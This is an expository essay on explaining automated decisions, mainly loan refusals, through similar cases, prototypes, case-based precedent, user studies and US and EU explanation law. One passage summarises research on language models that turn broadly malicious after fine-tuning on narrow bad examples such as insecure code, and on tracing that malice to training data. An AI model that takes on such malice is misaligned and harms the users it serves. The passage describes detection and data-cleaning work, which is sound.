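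In 2016 Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo proposed showing people two kinds of example. Prototypes are typical cases that together represent the data, and criticisms are cases that the prototypes represent badly. To choose prototypes, their method compares the whole dataset with a small selection from it:

mismatch = S(data, data) − 2 × S(data, prototypes) + S(prototypes, prototypes)

Here S is the average similarity between the members of two groups. The middle term favours prototypes that resemble many cases, and the last term penalises prototypes that resemble each other.

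If we measure similarity with the same bell curve as before, the best pair in the loan file is B, who defaulted, and C, who repaid. The criticism is then E, who doesn't closely resemble either of them. E had the same debt as the applicant but an income of 34, and repaid. Somebody who saw only B and C might conclude that borrowers repay if they owe little, but E shows that a higher income can also make up for a larger debt.

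Classifying applicants by whichever of the prototypes B and C is closer again gives the one-line rule about income minus twice the debt, but the full file with k = 3 produces a different rule. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8.5 would get the loan under the prototype rule but not under the full file's rule, because B and A outvote C. Prototypes can therefore represent the data fairly but still explain a particular decision wrongly. The bank could avoid this by using the prototypes to make its decisions, though those decisions might be less accurate.

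### A better risk who also defaulted

A borrower who looked safer than the refused applicant and still defaulted would explain the refusal more convincingly than the nearest stored case. The nearest case is B, who had a lower income and a higher debt than the applicant, so the applicant could fairly reply that B's default proves little. The safer-looking borrower supports what lawyers call an *a fortiori* argument: if the bank had to refuse even that borrower, it has more reason to refuse this applicant.

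Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, give the example of someone who wants to persuade a friend not to drive home from a bar. The best precedent is a person of the same sex and weight who had eaten just as little and drunk less, but was still over the legal limit. In earlier research they describe, an expert preferred a more marginal case of this kind to the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the new case.

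That research needed an expert to specify, for every feature and label, which differences would make a case more convincing. Bridge and Cummins found a way to do without this. In the simplest version, the program finds the nearest case that has the opposite label and lies across the boundary. It then shows the case closest to that one among those with the applicant's own label. By straight-line distance, the loan applicant's nearest borrower who repaid is C, and the defaulter closest to C is A, so the bank would show A instead of B. A defaulted despite earning two thousand euros more than the applicant and owing only one thousand more.

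Such a case does not always exist. Bridge and Cummins tested their programs on data from 127 people drinking in Dublin pubs. The simplest version had to fall back on the nearest neighbour 20% of the time, and a version with a stricter requirement 41% of the time.

The method also picks cases for how convincing they are, regardless of how much they contributed to the decision. A happens to be one of the applicant's three nearest neighbours, but in a larger file the chosen case might have had no vote. An applicant who sees only A also doesn't learn that C, the other borrower near the boundary, repaid.

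### When does one case settle the next?

A stricter version of the idea comes from research on legal precedent. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) treats training examples as court cases, building on a theory by John Horty. Somebody first has to state, for every feature, which direction favours which outcome. A past case then determines the outcome of a new one if the new case favours that outcome at least as strongly on every feature. If a court has classed a 30-year-old with five earlier offences as likely to reoffend, it must do the same for a 24-year-old with ten, assuming youth and earlier offences both count towards higher risk.

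The applicant's refusal fails this test. No borrower on file with an income of at least 30 and a debt of at most 10 defaulted, and none with an income of at most 30 and a debt of at least 10 repaid, so the precedents force neither outcome. A method that sometimes gives no answer has an advantage over k-NN, which always returns a label, even when the nearest cases don't settle the outcome.

Where precedents do force outcomes, a few of them can account for most of those outcomes. van Woerkom and colleagues call a case a landmark if no other case forces its outcome. Any decision that the whole file forces is also forced by a landmark, so the remaining cases are redundant. A file is fully consistent if no case forces an outcome that another case contradicts. The table shows some of their results. They used logistic regression to decide which direction of each feature favours which outcome.

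| Dataset | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, edible or poisonous | 8,124 | 23 | 100% |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 7,010 | 6,009 | 95.6% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Offenders relabelled by a fixed rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |

The mushroom dataset is close to ideal because 23 cases can replace more than eight thousand. The phone company's records look almost as consistent, but 86% of them are landmarks. Their high consistency is probably mainly because few customers can be compared on every feature, so the precedents seldom conflict or explain anything.

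The COMPAS data come from a controversy over American software that predicts reoffending, and the labels record whether people actually reoffended within two years. A 23-year-old man with eleven earlier offences did not reoffend. If his case is treated as a precedent, it forces the prediction "will not reoffend" for 4,036 others. A 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences did reoffend, which forces the opposite prediction for nearly 5,000. Van Woerkom and colleagues conclude that reoffending doesn't follow precedent, since one person's behaviour doesn't constrain anybody else's.

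They then kept only age and the number of earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a short rule. For example, the rule predicts reoffending for anyone with more than three earlier offences. The relabelled data were fully consistent, and six landmarks were enough to force every label. A fortiori cases therefore seem much better suited to explaining decisions than to explaining facts. A bank using them should take its precedents from its past refusals, not from its customers' past defaults, which depend partly on luck.

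But a nearest-neighbour classifier's decisions may not be consistent even with its own precedents. Suppose three people each owe 8.2 thousand euros. With the six loans on file and k = 3, the bank lends to the one who earns 30 thousand euros, refuses the one who earns 30.5 thousand, and lends to the one who earns 31 thousand. The second person's extra 500 euros bring them closer to A, who defaulted, than to F, who repaid. The third person earns another 500 euros, which brings them closer to F than to B, so the bank lends again. If the bank cited its loan to the first person as a precedent, the second would have good reason to expect a loan too.

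The approach can also fail because it assumes that each feature favours the same outcome regardless of the others. Van Woerkom and colleagues quote a counterexample in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging but together are a reason to go. They found the same problem in invented data about a benefit for people who visit a spouse in hospital, where a long distance counts in favour of the claim if the spouse is an outpatient and against it if the spouse is an inpatient. Only 48.5% of these cases were consistent. Removing distance, type of patient and sex, and adjusting the labels to match, made all of them consistent.

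### Concepts in place of single documents

For language models, income and debt have no obvious counterpart, since the input is a string of words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, look for a more general unit inside the network. The numbers that a network computes for a text, called activations, often contain directions that correspond to a concept, such as malice or flattery. Ordinary influence functions estimate how much a training example affected one particular answer. Concept Influence estimates how much it affected the strength of a chosen concept:

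influence of z on concept v = ∇f_v(x) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f_v(x) measures how active the concept is for the test prompt x, and the rest is the same as for ordinary influence functions. The change matters because influence scores for a single answer are often higher for documents that merely share its wording.

Kowal and colleagues tested this on models that become broadly malicious after further training on narrow bad examples, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Half of the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top ones, retrained the model and had another language model score how malicious it was. On all four datasets, Concept Influence was better than ordinary influence functions at identifying which examples to remove.

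They also grouped training examples by topic. One test prompt asked how to take revenge, and the model's violent answer happened to mention identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions attributed the answer to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence attributed it to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Removing whole groups also changed the model's malice more when Concept Influence had chosen the groups. A label such as "texts about crime" is closer to a general statement than a list of documents is, and nobody had to guess the label by reading the documents.

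A much faster version skips the gradients and measures each training example's similarity to the concept by multiplying the concept's direction by the example's activations. It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. On a collection of real conversations, it did best of all. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its malice score was 0.8 instead of 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 100.

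The version that needs less compute became unreliable when the training examples looked very different from the behaviour being explained. It sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in a set of mathematics problems with faulty solutions, which contain nothing resembling malice. It doesn't estimate what would happen if an example were missing, so it can find training data that look like the behaviour but not data that cause it in less obvious ways.

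Even the full method gives up some fidelity to gain generality. It explains how strongly a concept is active rather than the answer itself, and someone has to choose the concept beforehand. The topic labels came from a tool built for Google's Gemma, but the malicious model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The labels therefore describe how Gemma sorts the texts, and the Qwen model may have learned from something in them that has no label.

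## Do people understand a decision better when they are shown similar cases?

For a long time, researchers mostly assumed that similar cases help people understand a decision. *Position* (Dodge, 2022) cites a survey of 1,102 papers on explanation by example, fewer than five of which had adequately tested on users whether examples help. Similar cases seem promising because people already reason from them, as when a doctor remembers an earlier patient or an estate agent remembers an earlier sale.

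Existing experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure different things. Some measure whether people think a decision is fair, while others measure how often people notice that a computer is wrong. Someone can spot a wrong answer, or approve of a right one, without understanding how the computer reached it.

### What does Claire's accident have to do with Sarah?

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain to judge invented computer decisions about things like loans, promotions and car insurance. In one, a driver did not get the cheapest insurance. The explanation mentioned thousands of similar cases but described only one other customer, who was about the same age, drove about as much and had an accident the following year. Other versions of the explanation listed a weight for each fact about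 the customer, gave statistics for people of the same age or sex, or named changes that would have led to a better result.

In one experiment, 325 people each judged 12 cases with one of these four kinds of explanation or with none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. Another 65 people saw all four kinds for the same loan or insurance case. They rated the similar case lower than the list of helpful changes on the fairness of the process and the choice of factors. For loans, they also thought the outcome was less deserved when shown the similar case.

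Nineteen people gave some reasons while thinking aloud in a laboratory. One said Joel's poor performance in a job didn't mean Jing would also perform badly, because something else might have affected Joel. Another wanted lenders to look at a person's ability to repay, "not characteristics of others who couldn't pay back the loan". This is close to the causal objection that B's default has no effect on the applicant's finances.

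These complaints are as much about the decision as about the explanation. If a bank refuses applicants because of what similar borrowers did, an explanation that makes them uneasy about this may have helped them understand how the decision was made. Low fairness ratings are therefore weak evidence that people failed to understand the decision.

*Explaining Models* (Dodge, Liao and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with a real classifier, a logistic regression that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data. More than 160 workers from the website Mechanical Turk judged its predictions. A typical explanation was that the training set contained ten people identical to a defendant called Iliana, six of whom had reoffended.

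The workers judged this kind of explanation the least fair of the four. Some said they learned little about how the algorithm reached its conclusion. One objected that a defendant's prediction rested on only 22 identical people, of whom slightly more than half had reoffended. The statistics support this objection. If 12 of 22 people reoffended, the true rate for such people could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

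For 16% of the test cases, the explanation contradicted the prediction because most people with identical features had the opposite label. Logistic regression does not make predictions by counting the labels of identical people. The model used five features, each divided into two or five categories, which gives 200 possible profiles. It had only about a dozen adjustable numbers to fit them all, so it could not always match the majority label.

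A contradiction like this explains the output poorly, but it can be a good reason to doubt the output. The share of identical people who reoffended is a direct estimate of the probability the model is meant to predict. With enough such people, that estimate may be more accurate than the model's.

### Dodge's case against examples

Dodge later argued that designers shouldn't explain decisions with similar cases unless the classifier is k-NN or something like it. An explanation is sound if everything it implies about the system is true. "Two of the three most similar borrowers defaulted" implies that the classifier compared the applicant with those borrowers, which is true of k-NN but not of logistic regression. Dodge adds that there may be other objections to explaining decisions this way, even for k-NN.

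The same distance can mean different things in different places. Near the boundary between two labels, a small change can reverse a decision, while a much larger change far from the boundary can have no effect. Distances are even harder to interpret when relevant features are missing, as they nearly always are in files about people. If the bank in the loan example had recorded only incomes, the applicant's three nearest neighbours would be F, B and C, two of whom repaid.

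Dodge also thinks examples are too weak to support the claims people base on them. No number of examples proves a general statement, and a few counterexamples don't discredit a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time. To show examples, the company must also still have its training data and be free to show it, and even an anonymous record may contain enough details to identify someone.

The argument from soundness is the most convincing, but it doesn't rule out every use of similar cases. Designers can put a k-NN classifier on top of a neural network, as Su and colleagues did, and the neighbours then accurately explain its decisions. The objections to distance apply to the classifier as much as to the explanation. If the distance formula picks irrelevant neighbours, k-NN classifies badly, and showing the neighbours may help people notice.

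Dodge also cites a 2021 study by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, in which people received computer advice on managing diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved their understanding of the system. Both rules and examples seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and people did the task no better with either than with no explanation. Dodge concludes that the examples essentially only misled people. But the rules misled people too, so this result counts against both kinds of explanation.

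### Two wrong neighbours

The best early evidence for showing people examples comes from tests in which they try to catch a computer's mistakes. In 2021 Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen had 320 lay people and 11 experts check a network's labels for photographs. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that influenced the network, were no more helpful overall than the nearest training pictures. For dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the network alone. A heatmap doesn't show what the coloured parts should look like in a dog of that breed. With the nearest training pictures, viewers can compare the ears and muzzles themselves, which is the analysis Dowek found missing from the average distances.

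Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, looked more closely at how people use examples. Half of their 26 participants guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's answers while thinking aloud. For eight cases they also saw how much each feature had influenced the AI, and for the other eight, the two nearest training examples, each with the AI's answer and the true one.

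When predicting incomes, participants were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with feature weights and 71.1% with examples. For professions, the figures were 60.0%, 64.4% and 71.2%. The AI alone was right 62.5% of the time in both tasks. Copying the true label of the nearest example would have been right about 60% of the time, so copying alone can't explain how well participants did with examples.

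The examples helped most when the AI had been wrong about both. The table combines the two tasks and counts only cases that the AI got wrong.

| AI's answers on the two similar cases | Number of judgments | Participant was right |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 (87%) |
| One wrong | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Both right | 33 | 9 (27%) |

The AI was wrong about both examples only when its answer was also wrong, so two mistakes were a reliable warning. Chen and colleagues found that most participants who already disagreed with the AI quickly rejected its answer once they noticed both mistakes. Feature weights contain no warning as easy to see. They also interrupted people's own judgment, because some participants skimmed the highlighted words instead of reading the biography.

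Chen and colleagues call these numbers exploratory because the study was small. They had also deliberately chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. In ordinary use, the AI was right 80.8% of the time on incomes and 75.4% on professions. If participants kept their success rates from the study, both on cases the AI got right and on cases it got wrong, they would reach about 81% on incomes and 76% on professions with examples, practically the same as the AI alone, but only about 73% on both tasks with feature weights. The advantage of examples over feature weights therefore looks more robust than their advantage over always accepting the AI's answer.

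Eleven participants preferred feature weights, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Of the eleven who preferred feature weights, seven had done better with examples. People don't always prefer the explanation that helps them most, which weakens Dodge's argument from users' dislike of similar cases.

### Typical digits instead of similar ones

More recent research has tried to choose better examples. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested 98 English speakers on handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. A network labelled 36 digits, half of them wrongly, and participants judged whether each label was right by comparing the digit with three training examples of the predicted number.

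One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours. For the other group, the program first worked out which parts of the image mattered most to the network for each number. It also built a typical image of that number by taking the median brightness of each pixel. It then scored every training example N by

score = Σ ‖M × (N − P)‖²

where P is the typical image, each M is a mask that keeps only one important part, and the sum runs over the masks. The three examples with the lowest scores became the explanation.

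People who saw these examples judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% for the other group. They were also faster, taking 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. Most of the benefit came from wrong labels, which they rated as less believable than the other group did. The two groups rated correct labels almost the same. Seeing the examples did not make people trust the system more or find the explanations more helpful.

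The examples that worked better were less similar to the new digit than ordinary neighbours. The formula for choosing them doesn't include the new digit, which affects the choice mainly through the label the network gave it. If the network mistakes an odd-looking 4 for a 7, the 4's nearest neighbours among the 7s may be odd-looking too, which makes the mistake harder to see. Typical 7s make the difference obvious. They are more like prototypes than neighbours, and they help people check the label without showing which training data led to it.

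Ford and Keane had no group without explanations, so their study can't show whether either kind of example is better than none.

### Random highlights help almost as much

A control group matters because an explanation can affect people whatever it contains. In 2024 a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant improvement in decisions when people received explanations from AI. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating how much an explanation could help before testing it on people. They start from the value of the features themselves:

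value = R(features) − R(nothing)

R(features) is the best average score anyone could achieve using the features, and R(nothing) is the best anyone could achieve without them, for example by always giving the most common answer.

Guo and colleagues prove that explanations can't improve on R(features). A program calculates the explanation from the features and its own prediction, so the explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the features. For example, a loan officer who knew the probability of default for every income and debt would learn nothing from the records of B, A and C. Real loan officers don't know these probabilities, so old records can teach them something. An explanation can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal.

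They then reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, in which people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Showing people two similar reviews raised their accuracy by 8 percentage points compared with no explanation. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised it by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. These estimates are too uncertain to rank the three methods.

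Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so most of the 8 points may have little to do with the content of the similar reviews. Perhaps any sign of reasoning makes people more willing to accept the model's answers, or leads them to read the review more carefully. Studies can't rule this out if they only compare showing examples with showing no explanation.

The reanalysis also suggests that explanations have more potential to help when people do poorly on their own, as they did at detecting fake reviews. In another experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. No explanation changed their accuracy by more than 2 points, because they could already judge the reviews well. That experiment did not include similar cases among its explanations.

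### Moving a house one step at a time

Estate agents value a house by looking up the prices of similar houses, called comparables, and adjusting each price for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI predictions. Its program changes the comparable into the house being valued, ideally one attribute at a time, and shows how each change affects the price.

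| Change to the comparable | Effect on the price |
|---|---|
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 |
| Adjusted price | about $571,000 |

The same procedure reduces the price of a second comparable house from $710,000 to about $662,000. The program gives the more similar house slightly more weight and estimates a price of $620,000.

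Simpler methods assume that every extra square foot has the same effect on the price. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a path of straight segments to the model's predictions between the two houses, so a square foot can matter more at some points than at others. The program looks for the path with the lowest total of

λ₁F + λ₂S + λ₃D + λ₄M + λ₅E

where F is the mismatch with the model's predictions, S is the total amount of change in the attributes, and D is the largest number of times that any attribute changes. M penalises steps that reverse direction, and E penalises steps of uneven size. The λs set how much each term matters. In tests on house prices, giving more weight to any of the last four terms increased the mismatch, so an explanation that is easier to follow is less faithful to the model.

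People can question each specific step. In the example, moving the house 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown adds nearly $45,000, which a local buyer might well doubt. The steps are also only approximate. They add up to $29,000, but the model's own predictions for this house and the first comparable differ by about $50,000.

In the main experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries using one to four examples. One group saw only the examples. A second also saw a linear formula fitted to them, a third saw simple linear adjustments, and a fourth saw step-by-step adjustments. Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value, and Zhang and colleagues treated the midpoint as the participant's estimate.

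The group with step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors than every other group and gave narrower ranges. The linear formula and the simple adjustments were no better than plain examples. This suggests that adjusting examples helps only if the adjustments are accurate enough.

However, the screen also displayed an estimate, and the step-by-step method's estimates were the most accurate in tests without people. In a preliminary study with 25 participants, one described checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then following the adjusted price. Participants in the main experiment may have done the same. Their answers would then have been better because they saw a more accurate estimate, whether or not they understood the model.

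People's errors fell when they saw two examples instead of one, stayed low with three, and rose again with four. In the tests without people, each method became more accurate as the number of examples grew, up to the maximum of eight. So the fourth example probably contained useful information that people couldn't combine with the rest. Dowek worried about putting together bits of explanation from a huge dataset, and this result suggests that people can have the same trouble with only four houses.

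### Can people see what matters?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plain examples suit tasks where people easily recognise a resemblance, as with pictures and sounds, and that people need more support to compare many attributes. The photographs and the Kannada digits fit this suggestion well. People who can't read Kannada can still see that a stroke is missing. Biographies can also contain clues that are easy to recognise. One of Chen and colleagues' participants first took somebody for a psychologist, but changed the answer to teacher after noticing an organisation that also appeared in one of the examples.

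But people need to recognise which differences matter, as well as see the features. Few people know which words in a hotel review suggest that it's fake, even though they can read it easily, and seeing similar reviews helped them about as much as seeing random highlights. Examples can teach people which differences matter only if the relevant detail stands out when they compare two cases side by side.

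When a classifier predicts reoffending from past cases with identical recorded features, the reader has nothing to compare and learns only what percentage reoffended. If six out of ten did, the explanation can't show what distinguished them from the other four, because the file doesn't contain that information.

The income task doesn't fit the pattern, since examples helped even though the data was a table of attributes. The benefit seems to have come largely from seeing the AI's mistakes on similar people. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, which found no advantage for examples over feature weights, used only examples that the AI had labelled correctly. Participants in that study could not have seen such mistakes in the examples.

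A bank that uses k-NN could provide this warning by removing each neighbour from the file in turn and predicting its label from the remaining loans. With the six loans and k = 3, the predictions for B and C are right and the one for A is wrong. The classifier would have approved A, who defaulted, so if anything it was too lenient with a similar borrower, but the applicant might still take the mistake as a reason to doubt the refusal.

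## What explanation is owed to a person judged by similar cases?

Dowek lists four values that a clerk serves by explaining to a customer why her loan was refused. The explanation provides transparency, because she learns the rules that led to the refusal, and equality, because she can check that the same rules apply to everyone. It gives her agency, because she can use it to improve her application. The clerk also respects her dignity by treating her as a rational being on the same level as the clerk.

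Suppose the bank tells the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, "You resemble people who defaulted." If it also discloses the features, the distance formula and the number of neighbours, the applicant knows the procedure. But without the stored records, they can't work out what the decision would be if their income or debt were different.

Equality is harder for the applicant to check. The classifier runs the same calculation for everybody, but every applicant has different neighbours, so one person's neighbours reveal little about how the bank treats others. The calculation can also perpetuate past unequal treatment. Suppose the bank used to give men, but not women, an extra month before recording a late payment as a default. If the distance formula includes occupation, applicants from mostly female occupations will have more recorded defaults among their neighbours, even though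 gender isn't one of the features.

A rule that made loans depend on gender, like the rule about eye colour, would explain a refusal without justifying it. But Dowek still thinks people need an explanation before they can appeal to other values, such as gender equality. A woman who is told that the bank doesn't lend to women knows what to object to, but if she is told only that she resembles defaulters, she may never find out about the extra month.

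Telling an applicant that they resemble B doesn't help them change the outcome unless they know in what respect they resemble B. A counterfactual is more useful because it could show that the bank would have lent to them if their debt had been below 8,330 euros, though reducing their debt may also change their income.

As for dignity, Dowek says the clerk must explain the decision in a way the customer can understand, just as a court must provide an interpreter for someone who doesn't speak its language. A customer can easily understand "You resemble people who defaulted." But treating someone as a rational being presumably also means giving them a reason they can answer. If the customer replies that B's troubles have nothing to do with them, the clerk can only point to more borrowers. Some of the people Binns and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint.

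### A thousand people at a rodeo

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about whether a statistic about other people is enough to judge an individual. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Nobody issued tickets, and the organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that this person is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, and a civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Yet most people feel that the organisers should lose. The same evidence applies equally to every spectator, so the organisers could collect from all 1,000, including the 499 who had paid.

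*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Judith Jarvis Thomson, 1986) includes an example in which a driver crashes at night while avoiding a taxi. The only evidence about whose taxi it was is that Red Cab ran six of every ten taxis in town that night. Thomson argues that this evidence lacks the right causal connection with the accident. Red Cab's share would have been the same if a green taxi had caused the crash, so a jury that relied on it would be right only by luck. If a witness reports a red taxi, by contrast, the taxi's colour would normally have caused the report.

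The records of B and A fail Thomson's test, because B and A would have defaulted whether or not this applicant was going to repay. The applicant's own debt might pass, if debt causes default.

The main reply is that all evidence is statistical. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that evidence about an individual also depends on generalisations. For example, people trust a witness who reports a taxi's colour because witnesses usually get colours right. Suppose instead that witnesses are right only 60% of the time at night, and that the two companies have the same number of taxis on the road. A court that relied on a witness in this case would be wrong as often as a court that relied on Red Cab's 60% share in the original case, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the witness.

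David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested another reason in 2012. If courts held spectators liable because of how many others had sneaked in, buying a ticket wouldn't protect anyone from liability, so people would have less reason to buy one. The argument applies quite well to loans. A bank gives applicants a reason to pay their bills if it looks at whether they paid past ones, but not if it looks only at their neighbours' defaults.

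Some people base the objection on a right to be treated as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that this right requires at most using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, and that it can't rule out statistics. A bank could then respect the right by recording more about each applicant, although every added feature makes close neighbours harder to find. Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals includes giving weight to how they have used their freedom to shape their lives. On his view, a record of paid bills matters more than a postcode, even if the two predict default equally well.

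None of these arguments applies only to nearest-neighbour classifiers. The rule that income minus twice the debt must be at least 12 uses only the applicant's own figures, but the bank trusts it because of how other borrowers behaved. Anyone who objects in principle to judging people by others' behaviour has to object to the formula too. The objection is also weaker for loans than for lawsuits, because a refusal doesn't accuse the applicant of anything. If 60% of people with certain figures default, a bank that refuses 1,000 of them turns away about 400 who would have repaid, and most people accept that lenders have to work this way. The bank can reasonably be expected to give those 400 a chance to show that they are different, and for that they need to know which facts counted.

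### Naming the factors in the United States

American law requires lenders to name those facts. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Under the wording quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just cite its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

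In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires a lender's reasons to describe accurately the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, although listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It need not explain how or why a factor counted against somebody, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must give a reason such as "age of automobile" even when the connection with creditworthiness isn't clear.

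The comment describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a low score. The lender can cite the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the bank turned the rule about income and debt into a score that adds one point for each thousand euros of income and subtracts two for each thousand of debt, with a pass mark of 12. The six borrowers on file can serve as the earlier applicants.

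| | Points for income | Points for debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| E, the only one just above the pass mark | 34 | −20 | 14 |
| Average of all six | 30.5 | −18.7 | 11.8 |

Compared with E, the applicant falls short only on income. Compared with the average of all six, the applicant falls short more on debt than on income. The two methods therefore give different main reasons for the same refusal. With two factors, the bank can name both, but with fifty it would have to choose which to name.

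The comment discusses scoring systems and human judgment but doesn't mention nearest neighbours, so we have to infer how it applies to them. A list of neighbours would probably not be enough, because "two of the three most similar borrowers defaulted" names no factor and is close to just telling the applicant that their score was too low. A sufficient reason names factors but might leave some out. In the example with three yes-or-no features, feature 3 alone guarantees the label, and so do features 1 and 2 together. A bank that disclosed only feature 3 could be leaving out two principal reasons. A counterfactual has the same weakness, since advice to reduce debt doesn't show that a higher income would also have worked. Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals could probably both meet the duty if the bank checked that no important factor was missing.

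The CFPB's guidance on AI is no longer in force, but lenders still have a duty to state reasons because it comes from the regulation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that they must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and a later circular had warned them against ticking a reason on a sample form that didn't fit the case. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the agency withdrew 67 documents in all. The National Consumer Law Center notes that the agency didn't question the content of any of them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* adds that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final.

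Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has also expressly excluded liability for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others. A distance formula that includes occupation but not gender could have this effect. None of the three changes Cooley lists concerns the statement of reasons, but a woman who learned from those reasons that her occupation had counted against her would now find it harder to do anything about it under this regulation.

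### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European data protection law emphasizes the procedure more than the factors. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her indicated very good credit. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated with the same rule over a full year.

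By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, and its main purpose is to let people contest them. The complexity of a system is no excuse for giving no explanation. But a complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Dowek wants explanations to be short for much the same reason.

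Counterfactuals come closest to having the court's approval. Under the judgment, the Austrian court may find it enough to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The judgment permits this for one national court in a case about credit profiling, so it doesn't establish that every counterfactual is enough. A sufficient reason shows which changes would have made no difference, but the judgment doesn't discuss that kind of explanation.

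It is also an open question whether a list of neighbours would meet the duty. The bank could tell the applicant that it compared their income and debt with those of past borrowers, and refused because two of the three closest had defaulted. This describes the procedure and identifies the data used, so it might well be enough for a file with two features. The explanation would be less convincing if the bank measured distances between a network's embeddings, since the applicant wouldn't know the principle by which the network treated people as similar. If the bank decided with another kind of model and found similar borrowers afterwards, the explanation would fail because it wouldn't describe what the bank "actually applied".

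Details about the neighbours raise a further problem, because B's income, debt and default may be B's personal data. The court ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

### A right with an unclear starting date

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It applies to harmful decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used to assess credit. Unlike the right in CK's case, it can apply when a clerk makes the final decision.

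It is unclear whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 in December 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation the EU adopted in July 2026, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions, so on that wording the right already applies. But the rules that classify a credit system as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and without them it is uncertain which systems Article 86 covers. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until then. This is an inference from the dates, and the regulation doesn't resolve the point.

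The text doesn't specify the form of the explanation either. A list of neighbours would probably have to include the features that made them similar, since otherwise the applicant wouldn't learn the main elements of the decision. A sufficient reason or a counterfactual would supply some of those elements, but the bank would still have to explain what the system and the clerk each did.

### Disputing somebody else's record

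A person can also contest a decision by challenging the data behind it. Yang and colleagues proposed their search for the smallest removal set partly for this purpose. If the examples in the set are mislabeled or irrelevant to the person, the person has an argument for overturning the decision.

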